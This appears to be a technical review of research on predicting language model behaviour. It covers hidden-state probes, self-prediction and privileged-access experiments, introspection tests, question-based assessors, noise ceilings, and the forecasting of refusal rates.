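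A probe on this model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for a measure of how many words the premises and the conclusion shared. Part of the probe's success came from the conclusions themselves, since some of the altered ones sounded implausible. A probe still reached 0.817 when the input contained no premises. But some of the altered conclusions only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence. On these, the probe's AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so the model must have compared the conclusion with the premises.

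Most of this information was also in the scores the model gave to the tokens YES and NO, so someone with access to those scores could recover it without a probe. The gap between the two scores was larger for valid conclusions (AUROC 0.887), but it favoured YES in every case, so the model always chose YES. Requiring a larger gap for a YES increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. In larger models, the probe's advantage over the scores almost disappeared.

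| Measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the gap between the YES and NO scores | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model's written answers were less accurate partly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO.

Another task shows that a probe can use only what the model has computed. Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the smallest model whether the ant would end at a certain position. The probe's AUROC was 0.704 for paths of two or three steps but only 0.581, not much better than chance, for paths of four to six. The prompt contained all the information needed, since a short program that added up the moves would have been right every time. But the model had not done the calculation,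 so a simple probe had little to detect.

### Why the gain differs between tasks

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add to the information available without them. Their baseline combined the answer itself, its surface features, its text, the prompt, and confidence measures, including token scores and agreement between resampled replies. They then added a hidden-state probe's score and calculated the change in AUROC.

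In one of the two cybersecurity tasks, the model read a description of a software weakness or an attack method and had to recall its official identifier. A reply counted as an error if it contained an identifier that does not exist. The other task was a multiple-choice test. The last column of the table shows the gain as a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect AUROC of 1.

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain | Share of gap closed |
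|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 | 24% |

On their own, the probes did better on identifiers than on multiple-choice questions, but they added much less to the baseline. Whether an identifier exists depends only on the identifier, and many identifiers could appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier could memorise which were real. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, which left little for any other source to add.

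A multiple-choice answer such as "B" reveals almost nothing by itself, because whether it is right depends on the question. The baseline, a word-count classifier, could not learn much about cybersecurity from about 1,750 questions, but the subject model had learned about it during training. The model's hidden states could therefore supply knowledge that the baseline lacked.

The tasks differ much less when gains are measured as a share of the possible improvement. Hidden states closed about 14% of the remaining gap for identifiers and 16% to 24% for multiple choice. Llama's 24% is partly due to an incomplete baseline, which included only the text of the option Llama chose, although Llama usually explained its choice. When Li and colleagues added the full reply to the baseline, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039, which is 17% of the remaining gap.

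Hidden states look more valuable when the baseline is weaker. When Li and colleagues removed the token scores and the other confidence measures from the baseline, the gain from hidden states increased, but the combined predictor became less accurate.

A small gain can mean that the probe failed to use information in the hidden states, not that the information was missing. On the multiple-choice questions, replacing the logistic regression probe on Qwen's hidden states with a small neural network cut the gain from 0.029 to 0.0045, although the hidden states were the same.

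## Whether a model can predict itself better than an outsider can

A subject model's hidden states contain information that a small text classifier lacks, but another large language model may have most of the same information. To test whether a model has additional information about itself, researchers train it to predict its own behaviour, train a second model on the same records of that behaviour, and test both on new prompts. If the first model predicts better, they say it has privileged access.

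If the second model does as well, the useful information was in the prompt and the records, and any text-based predictor that scored lower was too weak to use it. If the subject model does better, it may contain information that isn't in the records, such as whether it memorised an obscure fact during training. Or it may only have an easier calculation to do, because it already contains the machinery that produces its replies. Missing information would lower the ceiling for outsiders without the model's weights, but a harder calculation would only make the ceiling harder to reach.

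### The original experiment

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own replies to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might have to give the second character of its reply if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions were whether the reply would be an even number, or whether it would favour the more profitable option. They asked about properties because a model could answer a question about the whole reply just by completing the phrase. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then compared its answer with its actual reply to the same prompt in a separate conversation at temperature zero.

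Without special training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. The table shows the results on six kinds of prompt that did not appear in the training data.

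| Model being predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted themselves better than the other could, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more examples would probably not have closed the gap. But GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

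All of these scores are far below the ceiling, which is close to 100% at temperature zero. GPT-4o had the full prompt, so missing context does not explain its score of 31.8%. Llama had everything needed to produce the reply, but it still predicted one property of that reply incorrectly about half the time.

Binder and colleagues also tested whether the predictions reflected the probability of each reply. Suppose a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is "a" 70% of the time, so a well-calibrated model would predict "a" with 70% probability. For Llama's completions of animal lists, training Llama to predict itself reduced the average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-training reduced it only to 21.3. The training examples gave only the most likely answer, so the models could not have copied the probabilities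 from them. The benefit for Llama was smaller on other properties.

In another test, they took the GPT-4o model that could predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour on other prompts too. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, although its training had included no predictions of the new behaviour. Self-prediction could be useful when a provider changes a model without notice, because a separate classifier would keep predicting the old behaviour until someone retrained it.

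On longer replies, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of their reply. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally simulating the start of its reply and working out the property from that, which would not be possible for a whole review. Probes on hidden states, however, predict length fairly well, so a model's hidden states may contain information about its reply that the model cannot report.

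The advantage also disappeared on a question of more practical interest, whether a model would change its answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 50%, so both models had learned a useful pattern, but it was one that an outsider could learn too.

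### When the outsider is nearly the same model

GPT-4o and Llama differ in training data, size and typical wording. An outsider with almost the same weights as the subject model would perform almost the same calculations and might predict the subject almost as well as the subject predicts itself. If accuracy rises steadily with the similarity of the two models, self-prediction is the case where the two are identical, and the subject's advantage doesn't require special access to its own workings.

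In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) asked 21 open models about grammar and about which word was likely to come next, then compared the answers with the probabilities the same models gave to the text. They credited a model with privileged access only if its answers predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. They found no evidence of such access.

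*Looking Inward* and this study do not directly contradict each other. Song, Hu and Mahowald looked for an ability that emerges without special training, and Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly before they received it. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) adds that the negative conclusion rests on null results, which do not prove that models have no advantage.

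If the similarity account is right, a near-copy of the subject model would predict it almost as well as the subject model predicts itself. A company that only wants good predictions could then train the copy without changing the model its customers use.

### Guessing the temperature

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can report their own sampling temperature. It responds to Comşa and Shanahan, who asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as introspection if the temperature had helped to cause it. Song and colleagues compare this to showing someone a thermometer reading taken while they slept and asking if they have a fever. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use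 with the same amount of computation or less.

One study tested two GPT models and two Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. Whatever the actual setting, every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a "factual" sentence. In a second experiment, a model judging the temperature of its own sentence did no better than other models that read the sentence and the prompt, and none did better than chance.

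Asking a model about its temperature is an unusually hard test of self-knowledge because the software applies the temperature after the model has computed its scores. Nothing in the prompt or in the hidden states before the first token depends on the temperature. Once some words have been sampled, a model could gain an advantage by checking whether they had low probabilities under its own predictions, which an outsider wouldn't know exactly, but these models showed no sign of doing so. Asking them would therefore not raise the ceiling for a predictor that hasn't been told the temperature.

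### Another model's hidden states

Asking a model about itself tests what it can put into words, but a probe can also use information that is missing from the model's answers. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or those of another model given the same question. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

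On the full sets, a model's own hidden states generally predicted its answers no better than another model's hidden states did. Gemma's were slightly better at predicting its own factual answers, but they were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' answers, so they seem to have been more informative in general.

One reason is that models tend to find the same questions hard. Any two of the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A probe can therefore use signs that the other model will fail as evidence that the subject model will too.

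Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other wrong, without retraining the probes. The table shows how much the AUROC rises when the probe uses the model's own hidden states instead of the best outside ones, averaged over layers. It includes a larger Qwen model that they added as a check.

| Model being predicted | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, models disagree | MATH, models disagree |
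|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

Where the models disagreed, their own states had a small but statistically significant advantage on trivia and none on mathematics. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it comes from each model's attempt to retrieve the fact from memory. Models memorise different facts, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem.

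The advantage is real evidence of private information but of little use for prediction. The reported figures imply that the models' own probes had an AUROC of about 0.49 to 0.57 on the disputed trivia questions, close to guessing. Selecting these questions also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because any information in its hidden states about the other model's success now makes its predictions worse. And nobody can pick out the disputed questions without first running both models.

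The results on the full sets change how to read the earlier comparisons between probes and text classifiers. In Kazei's study, a probe on a Llama model beat the best text-only predictor by more than 20 points on trivia. If a probe on another model's hidden states could have done nearly as well, most of that lead came from the weakness of the text-only predictors, which encoded almost no knowledge of the world. Kazei did not test this, and some of the lead may have been specific to Llama.

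### Labels that the input gives away

In some experiments, a model is asked to predict labels that researchers derived from its hidden states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines one by Ji-An and colleagues, who labelled sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" according to the model's hidden states as it read them. After seeing some labelled examples in the prompt, the model could predict the labels of new sentences, which seemed to require access to those states.

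Singh and colleagues trained probes on the fixed vectors that represent each token before the model processes any context. They averaged these vectors over the sentence, which discards word order and leaves little more than word counts. With the same number of examples, the probes matched or beat the model. Singh and colleagues also tested labels based on a direction in the hidden states that tracked whether a sentence was ethical. When they replaced this direction with one learned from randomly shuffled labels, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. The model had therefore probably been using the sentences rather than its own states to predict the original labels.

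They found the same problem in a study of prompts that contradict a fact the model knows. The labels divided cases into three groups by how strongly the hidden states favoured each claim. Probes that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% to 57%, while the models scored 42% to 54%. This comparison was less even, because the models had 30 examples and the probes could use up to 450.

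For these labels, even a simple predictor with no hidden states could match the models' accuracy. Singh and colleagues conclude only that these experiments cannot reveal private information, not that models lack it.

They also argue that privileged access would not be enough to establish introspection, which they define as requiring a model to represent its own states as states. The results in *Looking Inward* are compatible with a model that runs its usual calculation and reads off the result. This distinction matters for claims about self-awareness but not for the noise ceiling, because the prediction is equally accurate either way.

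### Predicting the effect of an edit

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used more natural questions. An automated investigator looked for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Predictors had to read the original conversation and say whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

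Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on 23,944 examples of their own behaviour and, separately, on the same number of examples of the other's. The outsider predicted each model as well as the model predicted itself. All four trained models matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which read only the conversation and had no training on either model's records.

Access to hidden states did not help outsiders either. Opus 4.8 predicted how edits would affect Gemma with an AUROC of 0.814 from the conversation alone. With tools that translate Gemma's hidden states into words or lists of concepts, it scored 0.808 to 0.812. The tools' descriptions often mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

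Sampling noise explains little of the remaining gap, because Karvonen and colleagues kept only edits that changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points or by at most 15. An ideal predictor with the model's weights could get nearly all the answers right by running both versions of the prompt. The study did not allow that, and Karvonen and colleagues note that nobody knows how well a predictor can do without it, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without running them.

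They are unsure why they found no privileged access when *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) had found it with the same two models. The earlier work used a narrower task, predicting whether removing a planted hint would change the model's answer. The effect may be fragile. Or a model's private information may give it an advantage only after it has learned the broad patterns in its behaviour, which an outsider can also learn. The 23,944 varied examples may be too few for the model to learn those patterns.

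Two other studies found no clear advantage. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a Llama model and a Qwen model explained each other's behaviour, and success depended at least as much on general ability as on whether a model was explaining itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways across sets of test questions. The average correlation between predicted and measured behaviour was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the test, 0.19 when they also had a record of their past behaviour, and 0.24 when they had the exact questions.

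Even with the exact questions, the typical correlation was only 27% of the noise ceiling. But Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records of the models' past behaviour, reached a correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the models predicting themselves. The records therefore contained useful information that the models did not use.

### Ratings of effort and ability

A model's rating of its own performance can be useful even if it reflects no private information. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models complete 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities. Effort and ability usually predicted mistakes better than confidence did. Effort worked best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence worked best on tasks that mainly required recalling facts. On a subset of the tasks, Claude Sonnet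 4.5's ability ratings predicted its mistakes with an AUROC of 0.89.

The ratings correlated only weakly with prompt and reply length, and they still predicted mistakes after Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for both. The ratings of effort, ability and confidence also largely remained useful after the researchers controlled for outside ratings of each task's difficulty. Larger models gave lower effort ratings on the same tasks, which suggests that the ratings depend on the model as well as the task.

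None of this shows privileged access, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not claim it does. The model gave most of its ratings after writing the reply, so they could reflect signs of trouble that any reader would notice. Controlling for length only crudely accounts for such signs. A stronger test would have a second model rate the same questions and replies.

In a smaller experiment, models were asked to reflect before answering and could decline to answer. Claude got 28.2% of a hard set of questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, it got 32.2% of the questions it answered right, and this rose to 39.4% when it first considered how much effort the task would take. Gemini 3.0 Flash improved only from 52.4% when it had to answer everything to 53.0% when it could decline and reflected in the same way. Claude's result shows that some information about difficulty is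 available before the reply, but it doesn't show that only Claude could have had that information.

### Where the evidence favours private information

The best behavioural evidence is still the 13-to-17-point advantage in *Looking Inward*, on short replies and simple properties. The similarity objection may explain this advantage, but the outsiders in that experiment still did worse, even with thousands of examples. The advantage on disputed factual questions in *Masked by Consensus* is much smaller, but its source is easier to understand. A record of a model's answers to other questions may not show whether it has memorized a particular actress's birthday.

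*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* suggests that a model's main advantage may be that it needs fewer examples. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B both learned to describe features of Llama's hidden states. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final score on four measures, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own final score, which was lower than Llama's. The experiment tested descriptions of internal features, not predictions of replies, but the result fits the earlier argument that hidden states make prediction easier without raising the ceiling.

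*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by other models that had given the same answers. The models' own explanations were more useful for predicting their behaviour on related questions, even when the other models were stronger. But all the other models came from different model families, so the comparison doesn't rule out that a more similar model's explanations would have been just as useful.

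To give a model private information, Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the pattern for a concept directly to the model's hidden states and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time with the best settings. An outsider with only the prompt could not do this, because nothing in the prompt reveals the concept.

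Singh and colleagues found that the open models they tested often also reported an injected thought when the prompt merely told them to be obsessed with something. The models may have detected that something was odd without detecting where it came from. The experiment shows that private information can reach a model's answers, but because nobody injects concepts in ordinary use, it doesn't show that this information would improve predictions of normal replies.

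### Self-knowledge and the random draw

Even with perfect information about its own response distribution, a model could not predict with certainty which reply the software would draw. In the animal example, its best guess at the second character would be right 70% of the time, as would the best guess of an outsider who knew the same probabilities.

If the model instead predicted itself by simulating one random reply, it would do worse. The simulated and real replies would be separate draws, so their second characters would match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). In the earlier example of safe, borderline and dangerous prompts, predicting refusals from one simulated draw would be 86.3% accurate, compared with 88.1% for always choosing the more likely outcome.

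A model could appear to beat this limit if it predicted its reply and then gave it in the same conversation, because the prediction would be part of the input to the reply. On a prompt that it refuses half the time, it could first output a prediction of whether it will refuse, then match that prediction every time. But the software would also have drawn the prediction at random, and neither the model nor an outsider could have predicted that draw correctly more than half the time.

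## How near existing predictors come, and what explains the gap

Many predictors of a language model's success use only the question, without asking the model about itself or reading its hidden states. Researchers call such a predictor an assessor. It is a separate model, trained on the subject model's past results, that estimates the chance of success on a new question before the subject model receives it. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) describes an ideal assessor as one whose remaining error depends only on the subject model's randomness. Such an assessor would reach the noise ceiling for the full input.

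### Three kinds of assessor on the same questions

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues built assessors for 15 subject models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They used 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, including law, chemistry, logic puzzles and olympiad mathematics.

One assessor was a random forest that predicted the probability of success from 19 numbers describing what each question demands. GPT-4o supplied 18 of them by rating the question from 0 to 5 on scales such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. Each step up a scale is meant to indicate that about a tenth as many people could answer the question. The 19th number recorded how hard the answer is to guess, which separates multiple-choice questions from open ones.

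Another assessor applied the same method to the average of the question's word embeddings, which discards word order. The last assessor was a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned to predict success directly from the question.

They scored the assessors by AUROC and calibration error. To calculate calibration error, they sorted the forecasts into ten bands and averaged the gaps between each band's average forecast and its actual success rate. A calibration error of 0.01 means an average gap of one percentage point. The figures in the table are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

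| Score and test questions | Rated demands | Averaged word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| AUROC, new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| AUROC, new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| Calibration error, familiar tasks | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Calibration error, new tasks | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| Calibration error, new benchmarks | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

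On familiar tasks, a simple predictor given 19 numbers did as well as a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that read the whole question. The simple predictor trained in four seconds on a laptop processor, while the Llama model took 300 hours on a graphics chip. But the four seconds exclude most of the computation, which GPT-4o had already done to produce almost 290,000 ratings. Like hidden states, the ratings add no new information, but they put the information in the question into a form that a simple predictor can use.

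The ratings' main advantage was on new benchmarks, where the word-embedding assessor did slightly worse than guessing and had an AUROC of only 0.398 for GPT-4o. The test's design may have contributed. Removing an easy benchmark from the training data lowers the average success rate in the data that remains, so an assessor with no useful information gives lower forecasts to the easier questions. If Zhou and colleagues pooled the forecasts for all the benchmarks before calculating the AUROC, this would push it below 0.5.

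Part of every score comes from recognising the type of question. When Zhou and colleagues used only three of the 19 numbers (how unusual the question is, how long it takes to work through, and how hard its answer is to guess), the average AUROC on familiar tasks was still 0.742. An assessor can therefore do fairly well on a varied set of questions without judging which of two similar questions is harder.

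### How much of the gap is noise

Zhou and colleagues do not report running any question more than once, so nobody knows exactly how far these assessors are from the ceiling. The temperature settings and scores strongly suggest a gap, though. Nine of the 15 models ran at temperature zero, where the ceiling for a predictor with the full input should be close to 1. GPT-4o, the most predictable model, was one of those nine, and the best AUROC for predicting it was 0.882.

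Grading errors could explain a little of that gap. Two language models graded the replies, and a manual check of 100 grades found 98 correct. If 2% of the grades given to GPT-4o's replies were wrong at random, even a perfect forecast of its real successes would have an AUROC of about 0.97. Sampling and grading together would still leave roughly 0.09 of the gap unexplained. Rounding differences may account for some of that, since the models wrote out their reasoning and long replies are less stable.

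The other six models were reasoning models that ran at a temperature of 0.6 or 1. They were somewhat harder to predict than models of similar accuracy at temperature zero. A reasoning model with 14 billion parameters was right 69.8% of the time, and the rated demands predicted its successes with an AUROC of 0.828. Llama 3.1 405B was right 68.3% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.870. In a pair of smaller models, the reasoning model had an accuracy of 35% and an AUROC of 0.781, while the other had an accuracy of 38% and an AUROC of 0.813. Sampling could cause these AUROC differences of 0.03 to 0.04, but so could anything else that distinguishes reasoning models. The differences are much smaller than the 0.13 gap between Llama 3.1 405B's AUROC and 1.

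Zhou and colleagues count lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions and memorised test questions among the irreducible sources of uncertainty. At temperature zero, neither is random. A model that guesses option C will pick C every time it gets the same prompt, and someone with its weights and the answer key could work out in advance whether it would be right. If a predictor can't tell whether the guess will be right, that is because it lacks this information.

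### Accepting only the questions a model will get right

Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) built *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark that scores a subject model and its assessor as a pair. They collected existing results for 41 models on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test covering many subjects. For 38 of the models, they also had results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks used as the unfamiliar material. They trained 12 assessors for each model, combining four ways of turning text into numbers with three types of classifier, which made 492 pairs. Assessors may use the subject model's hidden states from the question but not its reply, though these first assessors used only the text.

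A model that always fails is perfectly predictable but useless, so the main measure rewards both accuracy and predictability. The assessor accepts the questions it predicts the model will answer correctly and rejects the rest. The score is the largest share of questions it can accept while the model's error rate on them stays below a limit of 5%, 10% or 20%.

This measure has its own noise ceiling. The table uses the earlier example of safe, borderline and dangerous prompts, with refusals counted as errors. It shows the share of prompts that the best possible predictor could accept with each of two sets of information.

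| Tolerated error rate | Full prompt | Surface features that merge safe and borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 70% | 0% |
| 10% | 70% | 0% |
| 20% | 90% | 90% |

No prediction meets a tolerance of 1%, because the model refuses even safe prompts 2% of the time. At 20%, the two predictors look equally good. One of them has much better information, but the difference shows only at tolerances between these two levels.

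Pacchiardi and colleagues found a similar pattern. The best pairs accepted many questions at a tolerance of 20%, which is not very demanding when the best model is already right 75% of the time. The share of questions accepted fell sharply at 10% and 5%, and was close to zero for every assessor at stricter tolerances. Different pairs led at different tolerances, so a ranking at one tolerance is a poor guide to the ranking at another. The shares were even lower on the unfamiliar reasoning tasks.

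Most of the assessors had learned very little, with AUROCs close to 0.5, and only a few approached 0.7. The assessors in the *General Scales* study averaged over 0.8, but the two sets of figures are not comparable. A collection of 63 tasks has many more pairs of questions that are easy to tell apart, such as an olympiad problem and a reading exercise, than a single multiple-choice test does.

Pacchiardi and colleagues found that richer text features made forecasts worse for the less accurate models. This shows only that the assessors learned patterns that did not carry over to new questions. The researchers suggest that these models are intrinsically hard to predict, which may be true. But like Zhou and colleagues, they did not resample the subject models, so a low score could reflect noisy replies, a weak assessor or both.

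Their list of GPT-4o's most surprising results has the same ambiguity. The questions it got wrong despite a confident forecast of success were short and often looked straightforward. The questions it unexpectedly got right were long and often about law or engineering. Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute the surprises to GPT-4o, because the assessor's estimates were reasonable. But an estimate that is reasonable given a question's length and topic can still miss something a better predictor would find.

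### Dividing a shortfall into its causes

A company that controls its own service can find out which explanation applies. Suppose its predictor forecasts refusals from word counts in the latest message and has a Brier score of 0.130. The numbers here are invented, but the steps would work for any yes-or-no outcome.

The company should start by sending each full input twice, in fresh contexts and at the temperature its customers get. When it does, 13.6% of the pairs differ in outcome. Half of that, 0.068, is the lowest Brier score any predictor could reach before the reply begins. The estimate will be too low if the server returns saved replies or reuses a random seed. The estimate also includes any random errors by the judge that labels the replies, which the company can measure by having the judge label identical texts twice.

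The next step keeps the message fixed and varies the context, drawing a new system prompt and new earlier turns for each reply. Now 16.0% of pairs differ, so the floor for a predictor that has only the message is 0.080. Missing context therefore adds 0.012 to the floor. The message must really occur in the contexts used. Pasting "make it shorter" into random conversations would create inputs that no user sends and could make context seem far more important than it is. Testing only two similar system prompts would make context seem less important than it is.

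The other 0.050 is the predictor's error in estimating the refusal probability from the message. The company improves the predictor in stages to see what reduces this error.

| Predictor | Brier score | Distance from the floor of 0.068 |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts from the message | 0.130 | 0.062 |
| Strong text model with the full input | 0.095 | 0.027 |
| The same, with hidden states added | 0.085 | 0.017 |
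| The same, with four times the training data | 0.078 | 0.010 |

Replacing word counts with a strong text model shows how much the old features left out, but it changes both the information and the method, so the company should also train the text model on the message alone. Near-copies of test prompts in the training data would exaggerate the gain. A gain on familiar prompts may also shrink or disappear on new ones. The fine-tuned Llama assessor's AUROC, for example, fell from 0.840 to 0.692 on new benchmarks.

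Adding the subject model's hidden states to the predictor shows how much that model has worked out from the input that the text model has not. The company must take the states from before the reply starts, so that they don't reflect any of the random draws used to sample it. A small gain may only mean that the probe is too weak to use the information in the states. If the gain is large, the company should also try another model's hidden states, since those might have helped just as much.

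To test whether a lack of training data explains the gap, the company trains the predictor on a quarter of the examples, then half, then all of them. If the score is still improving at the end, more data should help. If the score levels off, the result is harder to interpret, because the predictor may be as good as it can get, it may be too simple to benefit from more data, or the extra examples may be of the wrong kind.

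The credit each stage receives depends on the order of the stages. If the company added hidden states to the word counts first, the hidden states would get credit for much of what the text model also supplies.

The remaining 0.010 of the gap is unexplained. It cannot be sampling noise, because it lies above the floor, and running the subject model would remove most of it. If the company used the share of refusals in 20 earlier replies to the same input as its forecast for the next one, the expected Brier score would be 0.068 × (1 + 1/20), or about 0.071. This shows that the information needed for a better forecast exists, but the method is rarely practical because generating 20 replies takes far more computation than generating the one being predicted.

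### The case of refusals

Reuter and Schulze's 2023 study of ChatGPT's refusals included none of these steps. Their best classifier predicted refusals from the question alone with 76% accuracy, and they doubted that randomness was the limiting factor.

Later measurements support them. In Larsen's tests, single replies from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. If ChatGPT had been about as stable, sampling noise would have given even a perfect predictor an error rate between 1% and 10%. The classifier's error rate was 24%, so at least 14 percentage points would have had another cause.

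If the ceiling is 87%, the more pessimistic estimate given earlier for this model at a temperature of 1, noise would account for 13 points, about half of the classifier's error.

The comparison is only indicative, because both the models and the questions differed. ChatGPT in 2023 was probably much larger than the models Larsen tested. Larsen's requests were openly harmful, while Reuter and Schulze used ordinary and provocative questions from Quora. ChatGPT answered only 53% of the provocative ones. Many of these may have been borderline, which would lower the ceiling, or ChatGPT may have consistently answered half of them and consistently refused the rest, which would leave the ceiling unchanged.

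The labels also differ. Larsen used three, so replies can differ in more ways, whereas Reuter and Schulze used two and counted some evasive or disclaimed answers as refusals. Reuter and Schulze also suggest that having several people label the replies would reduce personal bias. If people often disagreed about what counts as a refusal, that would limit a predictor's score even if ChatGPT always gave the same reply.

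Based on the 2023 results alone, the ceiling could be almost anywhere between 76%, the classifier's accuracy, and 100%. Collecting two replies to each of the 985 test questions would have narrowed this range considerably. For example, if the two replies had differed on 10% of the questions, E[p(1 − p)] would have been about 0.05 and the ceiling between 90% and 95%, with a sampling error of a point or two from the limited number of questions.

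### Predicting rates

Sampling noise makes single replies hard to predict, but it largely cancels out over many replies. In the three-group example, the best guess about one prompt is wrong 11.9% of the time. Yet a predictor that knows the refusal probability of each of 1,000 prompts can forecast their overall refusal rate with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. The formula is

standard deviation of the rate = √(E[p(1 − p)] / n)

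where n is the number of prompts. With the example's value of 0.068, the standard deviation is 2.6 points for 100 prompts and 0.3 points for 10,000.

Most of this precision comes from averaging rather than from knowing the prompts. Someone who knew only that the model refuses 20.9% of such prompts overall could forecast the refusal rate for a random 1,000 of them with an error standard deviation of 1.3 points.

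Averaging removes only independent errors. If the provider changes the model so that it refuses every kind of prompt three percentage points more often, the forecast refusal rate will be three points too low however many prompts are averaged. Poor calibration on unfamiliar material causes the same kind of error. On new benchmarks, the average gap between forecast and actual success rates was 3.7 points for the rated demands and 12.1 points for the fine-tuned Llama model. Adding more questions from the same benchmarks would not shrink those gaps.

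### Why the forecast should be a probability

Predicting a rate requires probabilities. In the three-group example, the true refusal rate is 20.9%. Averaging the prompts' refusal probabilities gives that figure, but counting the guesses of the most accurate yes-or-no predictor would give 10% or 30%, depending on which way it guessed for borderline prompts.

Probabilities also let a user account for errors that have different costs. Suppose an unexpected refusal costs a business five units, and passing the prompt to a member of staff costs one. The business should pass on every prompt with a refusal probability above 20%, which includes the borderline ones. Its average cost is then 0.37 units per prompt. If it instead uses a yes-or-no predictor that guesses "answered" for borderline prompts, the average cost is 0.67 units, even though no predictor can be more accurate.

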